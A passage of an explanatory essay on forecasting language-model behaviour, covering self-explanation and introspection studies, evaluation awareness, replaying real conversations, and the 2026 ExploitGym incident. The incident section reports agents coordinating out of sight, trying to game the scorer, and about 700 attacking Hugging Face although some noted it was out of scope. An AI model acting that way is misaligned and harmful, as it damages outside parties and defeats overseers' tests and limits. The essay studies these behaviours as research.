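In the questions about income, explanations were no more likely to mislead when the two people differed in race, sex or age than when they didn't, which counts against the idea that models conceal socially sensitive reasons. In the questions about breast cancer, the risk of a highly misleading explanation was 83% higher when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy. Mayne and colleagues think that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the features that matter for the task.

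### When people do the predicting

The predictors in these experiments were language models, but Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave a similar task to 28 volunteers. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then guessed how GPT-4 would answer an altered version of the question.

The alterations were based on the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation. Some changed a quantity, turning "Do all birds fly?" into "Do some birds fly?" Others replaced a word with a related one, added background facts, or changed an assumption, for instance by asking whether Mount Fuji would stick out of the Sea of Japan if the sea level were 4,000 metres higher. For comparison, three language models wrote altered questions without following these principles.

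With explanations, the volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4%. The difference in accuracy is 14 correct guesses out of 700, which could be due to chance. Accuracy improved most on questions with added facts, from 76 to 82%. On questions with a changed assumption, people were right only 40% of the time even with the explanation, below the 50% expected from chance.

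The volunteers also wrote down how they had made their guesses. A model's explanation helped when it stated a criterion that also applied to the new question, but a persuasive detail sometimes misled them. One volunteer noticed that an explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly inferred that GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous.

Hong and Roth also used language models as predictors and found much larger gains, partly because of the scoring. The models, unlike the volunteers, could decline to guess, and the researchers counted this as a wrong answer. In one condition, explanations raised GPT-4.1's overall accuracy from 66.0% to 80.9%, mainly because it declined less often. When it guessed, it was right 86.0% of the time without explanations and 88.1% with them.

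GPT-4 is an old model, and newer models' explanations might help people more. But if explanations raise confidence much more than accuracy, users may trust their own forecasts too much.

### Do models know something about themselves that others don't?

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation would help a predictor, whoever wrote it, by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, also expected the employee to leave, but stressed that her salary and position were low for someone of her age and education. When the second profile gave her a higher degree and more years at the company, GPT-5.2 changed its answer to no and Sonnet still said yes. All five predictors guessed GPT-5.2's new answer correctly when they had its own explanation, and incorrectly when they had Sonnet's.

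On average the difference was much smaller. The advantage of a model's own explanations over those from other families ranged from 1.7 points of normalised gain for the Gemma 3 family to 4.3 for GPT-5. In the Qwen 3 family, the models' own explanations had a normalised gain of 34.2%. Explanations from other families, whose models had seen only the question and the answer, had a gain of 31.2%, roughly nine tenths as much.

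The remaining tenth can't come from persuading predictors to expect the same answer again, because both explanations defend the same answer. For the Gemma 3 models, it can't come from hidden reasoning either, because they don't produce any. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about themselves that an outsider can't get from their inputs and outputs.

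Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) had earlier tested privileged self-knowledge directly in *Looking Inward*. They asked models about their own answers to hypothetical prompts. For example, a model might have to say what the second letter of its output would be if it were asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

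The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 facts of this kind about its own behaviour, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same number of facts about Llama's behaviour. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted it correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%.

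GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama barely improved after 10,000 examples and levelled off at 35.2%, so more examples did not close the gap. One might expect more examples to help with the medical profiles. They probably didn't help here because the second letter of a completion depends on the exact word the model would write, which no short list of features determines.

Binder and colleagues also looked for indirect evidence of privileged self-knowledge. They took a GPT-4o model already trained to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. This changed its behaviour without giving it any new facts about itself. Afterwards, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The researchers speculate that the model simulates itself, for example by computing the word it would write and then picking out the second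 letter, but they didn't test this.

If self-simulation is the mechanism, models' self-predictions add little for anyone who can run the model, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge, because they can give it the prompt and read the answer. Models also couldn't predict properties of long outputs, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. Self-prediction had no advantage for sycophancy. Asked whether Llama would change an answer after "Are you sure?", Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, was right 76.5% of the time.

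In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) instead found no privileged access. They object that a model may predict itself better than another model can simply because the two models differ. A fairer comparison would be with a nearly identical model, so their 21 open models included some that differed only in the random numbers used to start training.

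They measured each model's knowledge of grammar directly, by comparing the probabilities it assigns to two sentences, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", and also by asking it which sentence is better English. If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities more closely than they match its twin's.

Models' answers matched probabilities somewhat better when the two came from similar models, but a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity predicted. Even within one model the match was weak, with correlations of at most 0.25. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text, had the same outcome.

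These results conflict less than they seem to. Song, Mahowald and Hu didn't train their models to report on themselves, and before such training Binder and colleagues' models also predicted themselves poorly, about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. But Binder and colleagues didn't test how well a model could be predicted by another very similar to it, so a model very similar to Llama might have predicted Llama's answers almost as well as Llama did.

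The second negative result concerns temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Earlier researchers asked models to write a sentence and judge from it whether their temperature was high or low, and counted a right answer as a simple form of introspection. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, compare this to showing someone a thermometer and asking whether they have a fever. They propose calling it introspection only if a model's method of learning about itself is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with equal or less computation.

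The four models tested, from OpenAI and Google, did not meet that standard. They nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. They were no better at judging their own temperature than other models were, and no model did better than guessing.

This is weak evidence about explanations. The reasons for an answer, if there are any, lie in the network's computation, but temperature takes effect only after the network has computed its probabilities. A model can learn about the temperature only from the words already chosen, which an outsider can read too.

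A model's activations sometimes contain information that an outsider lacks. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Probes that read another model's activations mostly did as well as probes that read the model's own, partly because the models tended to get the same questions right. On questions that only one model got right, probes that read the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. This doesn't show that a model can put the information into words.

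Mayne and colleagues' comparison is open to the same objection as Binder and colleagues', since the substitute explanations all came from other model families. The weights that make a model take an employee's short tenure into account could also make it mention tenure when asked for a reason, without any introspection. A very similar model would then mention it too. Researchers could check this by swapping explanations between models that differ only in their random starting point. If the advantage of a model's own explanations disappeared, they would still be useful, but only because they come from a system that behaves in the same way.

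## Tests, real use and incidents

Tests before release may not predict how a model behaves afterwards if the model responds to signs that it is being tested. OpenAI's alignment researchers write that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests, citing work on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o3.

### What "it believes this is a test" predicts

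Suppose a model acts harmfully in 4% of the runs of a simulated office scenario. A tester who extrapolates from that rate will expect about 4% in real offices. Someone who thinks the model restrains itself when it believes it is being tested will expect more. To use invented numbers, the model might recognise 90% of the runs as tests and act harmfully in 2% of those, but in 22% of the runs it believes are real. The overall rate would then be 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 22% = 4%. If the model mistook only 5% of real situations for tests, the forecast for real use would be 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 22% = 21%.

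Attributing to the model a belief that it is in a test also lets testers make predictions about signs that nobody has tried yet. An invented company name, a suspiciously convenient email and a note that the exercise ends at noon have little in common as text. If each works by convincing the model that it is in a test, then two signs that convince it equally often should reduce harmful actions equally. Miller's thirst variable led to predictions of the same kind. A tester who avoids mental terms can measure the effect of each sign separately, but has to do so for every new sign.

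Knowing that a model believes it is being tested doesn't help predict its behaviour unless we also know what it wants. A model that wants to make a good impression should behave better in a test, while one that cares only about real consequences may behave worse, because its actions in a test have none.

One way to look for such an effect is to sort runs by whether the model writes in its reasoning that the scenario is a test, then compare the rates of harmful action. But the statement and the action may have a common cause. Suppose the model reasons carefully in 100 runs and hastily in another 100. In the careful runs, it mentions a test 80% of the time and acts harmfully 5% of the time. In the hasty runs, it mentions a test 20% of the time and acts harmfully 45% of the time. Within each group, harmful action is equally common whether or not the model mentions a test. Even so, across both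 groups, 13 of the 100 runs that mention a test end in a harmful action, compared with 37 of the 100 that don't.

The model's statement would still help to forecast further runs of the same scenario, but it would mislead anyone predicting the effect of removing the signs of a test. In this example, removing them would leave the overall rate at 25%, because the restraint came from careful reasoning.

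Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. When Anthropic's researchers audited models in simulated deployments, they chose their main case studies from transcripts in which the model didn't say it was being evaluated. They say this selection is far from enough to rule out subtler kinds of awareness. The Jerusalem Post describes an Anthropic method that turns activations into readable text. During simulated blackmail and destructive coding tests, the text sometimes indicated that the model had recognised an evaluation without saying so.

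Reading the activations lets a researcher sort the runs more accurately, but careful reasoning could still cause both the recognition and the restraint. To test whether recognition restrains the model, the researcher has to change the recognition without changing the prompt, for example by steering the activations away from it and comparing the result with steering along random directions. In the example above, the rate of harmful actions would stay at 25%. If it rose, recognition would be part of what restrains the model. The direction might still represent something less like a belief, such as a resemblance to the exercises and exam questions in the training text. Distinguishing these possibilities would require a situation that reads like an exercise but that the model has good reason to think is real.

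### Replaying real conversations

Testers can also avoid the problem by making tests resemble ordinary use. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, point out that hand-written and synthetic prompts can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognisable as tests. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers instead take recent conversations between users and an older model, delete the older model's reply and have the new model write one. They count how often the new replies show some unwanted behaviour, such as lying about tools, to forecast how often it will occur after release. They then check the forecast against real conversations with the released model.

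GPT-5.2 could not tell the replays from real use. When the researchers asked it to classify conversations, it called 5.4% of the real ones and 5.1% of the replayed ones tests. Its balanced accuracy was just under 50%, about the same as guessing. Its written reasoning also mentioned evaluation and oversight about equally often in replays and in real use. However, it classified traditional evaluations, such as standard coding benchmarks, as tests almost every time.

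OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations with successive models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It registered forecasts for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour before releasing GPT-5.4, but made the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively. Across all these models, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000, that would mean a forecast of 15 or about 7. The largest errors could be roughly ten times larger.

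Developers most need forecasts for behaviours that are about to become more or less common. Among behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 with GPT-5.4, the replays predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Deliberately difficult prompts, which OpenAI uses when deciding on releases, did so 54% of the time, little better than chance. So prompts that are good at provoking failures can be poor at predicting whether those failures will become more common.

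The replays also gave more accurate rates for these behaviours than a forecast that repeated the previous model's rates. This comparison favours the replays, because wherever a rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, repeating the old rate must be wrong by at least that much. A fairer comparison would include behaviours whose rates stayed the same, where repeating the old rate works well, since nobody knows beforehand which behaviours will change.

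To find out where the errors came from, the researchers replayed conversations with the same model that had originally taken part in them, so any difference in the rates had to come from the replay itself. The replay caused much of the error, especially in the worst forecasts. Web searches and folders of files are hard to reproduce as they were at the time, so for coding agents OpenAI had another language model imitate the tools, using the original record and files, among other things. A classifier then did little better than chance at telling the real records from the simulated ones.

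Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private conversations. With 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is still accurate enough to be useful for common behaviours.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. By the 3/*n* bound, ruling out even that rate takes 600,000 messages without a failure. Users may also do new things with a new model. The replays would have revealed the one new kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI found in these releases, in which a model used its browser as a calculator and presented this as a search. But some failures appear only after people start using a model, according to *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), which looks for them in how users respond to the model's answers.

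The researchers make these forecasts without attributing beliefs to the models, although they detect some behaviours by reading the models' reasoning. Mentalistic description helped earlier, when it gave testers a reason to suspect that tests a model could recognise would mislead them. Once the tests resemble real use closely enough, forecasters no longer need to know what the model believes about the tests.

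### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

Replaying past use doesn't help when a setting is new. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents (models that use tools to work through long tasks) on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to use a specified weakness in a program to obtain a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

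METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) tried to establish why. METR, which evaluates AI models, used about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. It considered whether the agents wanted to steal the answers to their tasks or to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and concluded that the second seemed to be the main motive.

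Its best evidence is that the agents already knew how to work out any task's flag without doing the task, having found a method within hours of setting up the message board. They didn't simply submit the flags, because they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and expected a second check on whether they had used the intended weakness. Many were also confident that their own task was impossible, in which case there was no proper solution to steal. They hoped that records of other agents' attempts would show how the scorer made its decisions.

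METR also had a language model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these agents, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or in records of other attempts, so most showed interest in both. When the language model had to pick one main motive for each agent, it picked the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR didn't check these labels carefully and considers the two motives hard to separate, since an agent could want the records to learn about the scorer.

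In its first account, in July, OpenAI favoured the other motive, saying that the models had set out to obtain test solutions and were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". Its August technical report also says that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on the same day as METR's findings, calls looking up solutions "a primary driver". But it adds that most agents already had the right flag, and that many kept attacking Hugging Face because of what they believed about the scorer.

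The accounts conflict less if "solution" can mean either the flag itself or a worked example of how to obtain it properly. An agent that already has the flag gains nothing by stealing it again, but it could still use a worked example if it expects a second check. In that case, it wants a solution because of what it believes about the scorer.

Neither motive explains everything the agents did. Of the same sample of 100, 66 showed a broader interest in gaining access or infrastructure that the group could share, 44 were exploring opportunistically, and 21 wanted to help the other agents. Elsewhere on the board, agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the others. METR found that agents often had no clear idea of how the attack would help them. The table shows what we would have expected the agents to do under each of three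 motives.

| Agent's situation | It wants the flag | It wants to get past the scorer | It wants to help the other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the flag and expects a second check | Submits it | Keeps looking for a way round the check | Carries on |
| Has the flag and learns that there is no second check | Submits it | Submits it | Carries on while the others need help |
| Has no flag and no contact with other agents | Looks for the flag | Looks for the flag and for information about the scorer | Has nobody to help |

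The first row describes what happened, which counts against the simplest version of the theft explanation. The situation in the second row would distinguish between the other two motives, and an experimenter could create it by telling the agents the truth, which is that OpenAI's scorer had no second check. The agents could therefore have submitted their flags at the start, and attacking Hugging Face did not raise their score.

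These agents plainly knew that they were taking a test, since they reasoned constantly about how it would be scored. A forecaster who expected models to behave well when they recognised a test would have been badly wrong. The agents also knew that Hugging Face was a real company outside the test. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another reasoned that the attack was out of scope but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. The description "it believes this is a test" is too coarse, because an agent can believe that its task is a test without believing that everything it encounters during the task is part of the test.

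The agents' remarks about ethics were also a poor guide to their behaviour, and would have led a reader to expect many more refusals. METR found that the agents often recognised the attack as out of scope and sometimes called it unethical, but that these concerns rarely limited what they did. A few agents did refuse to take part, and one agent that proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access dropped the idea when another vetoed it as social engineering.

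### Forecasting the next incident

Without attributing motives to the agents, one can predict fairly well which of them took part. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. Those 198 make up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one the models had solved. Agents were also more likely to use the board if OpenAI had allowed them more reasoning. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined it.

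The agents' training history supports the same conclusion. OpenAI found that probing of the surrounding systems and serious cases of unauthorised communication had both increased during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had rewarded some of this behaviour. A behaviourist explanation based on these rewards makes further probing likely whenever a task is too hard, but it doesn't indicate what the agents will look for. Their motives do, which matters to a developer deciding whether to hide the solutions, publish the scoring rules or cut the agents off from one another.

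But a motive found after an incident has no record of successful predictions. METR's transcripts come almost entirely from agents that had used the message board, whereas tens of thousands of agents took the test. If 97% of the agents that stayed off the board also wanted to know about the scorer, the motive wouldn't help to predict which agents attack. Even a complete set of transcripts would come from a single incident in which the agents shared messages and influenced one another, so the 700 attackers can't be counted as 700 independent cases.

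The agents' stated reasons may not have been the causes of what they did, and METR had to rely on a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to find and summarise those reasons. The same model supplied about 5% of the agents under investigation. METR noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent had deliberately given a malicious contribution a harmless description.

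METR's agreed scope excluded three questions relevant to prediction: whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to cover these questions. Researchers would have to run agents in those other circumstances to answer the second question. METR couldn't do this with the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

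OpenAI has since built a test that measures how often a model tries to compromise outside systems while it works on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could be more than 100 times lower when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. Nobody could have derived that figure from the agents' motives. But the same test could compare the motives if forecasters wrote down what each would lead the agents to do, and OpenAI then told half the agents that only the flag counts.
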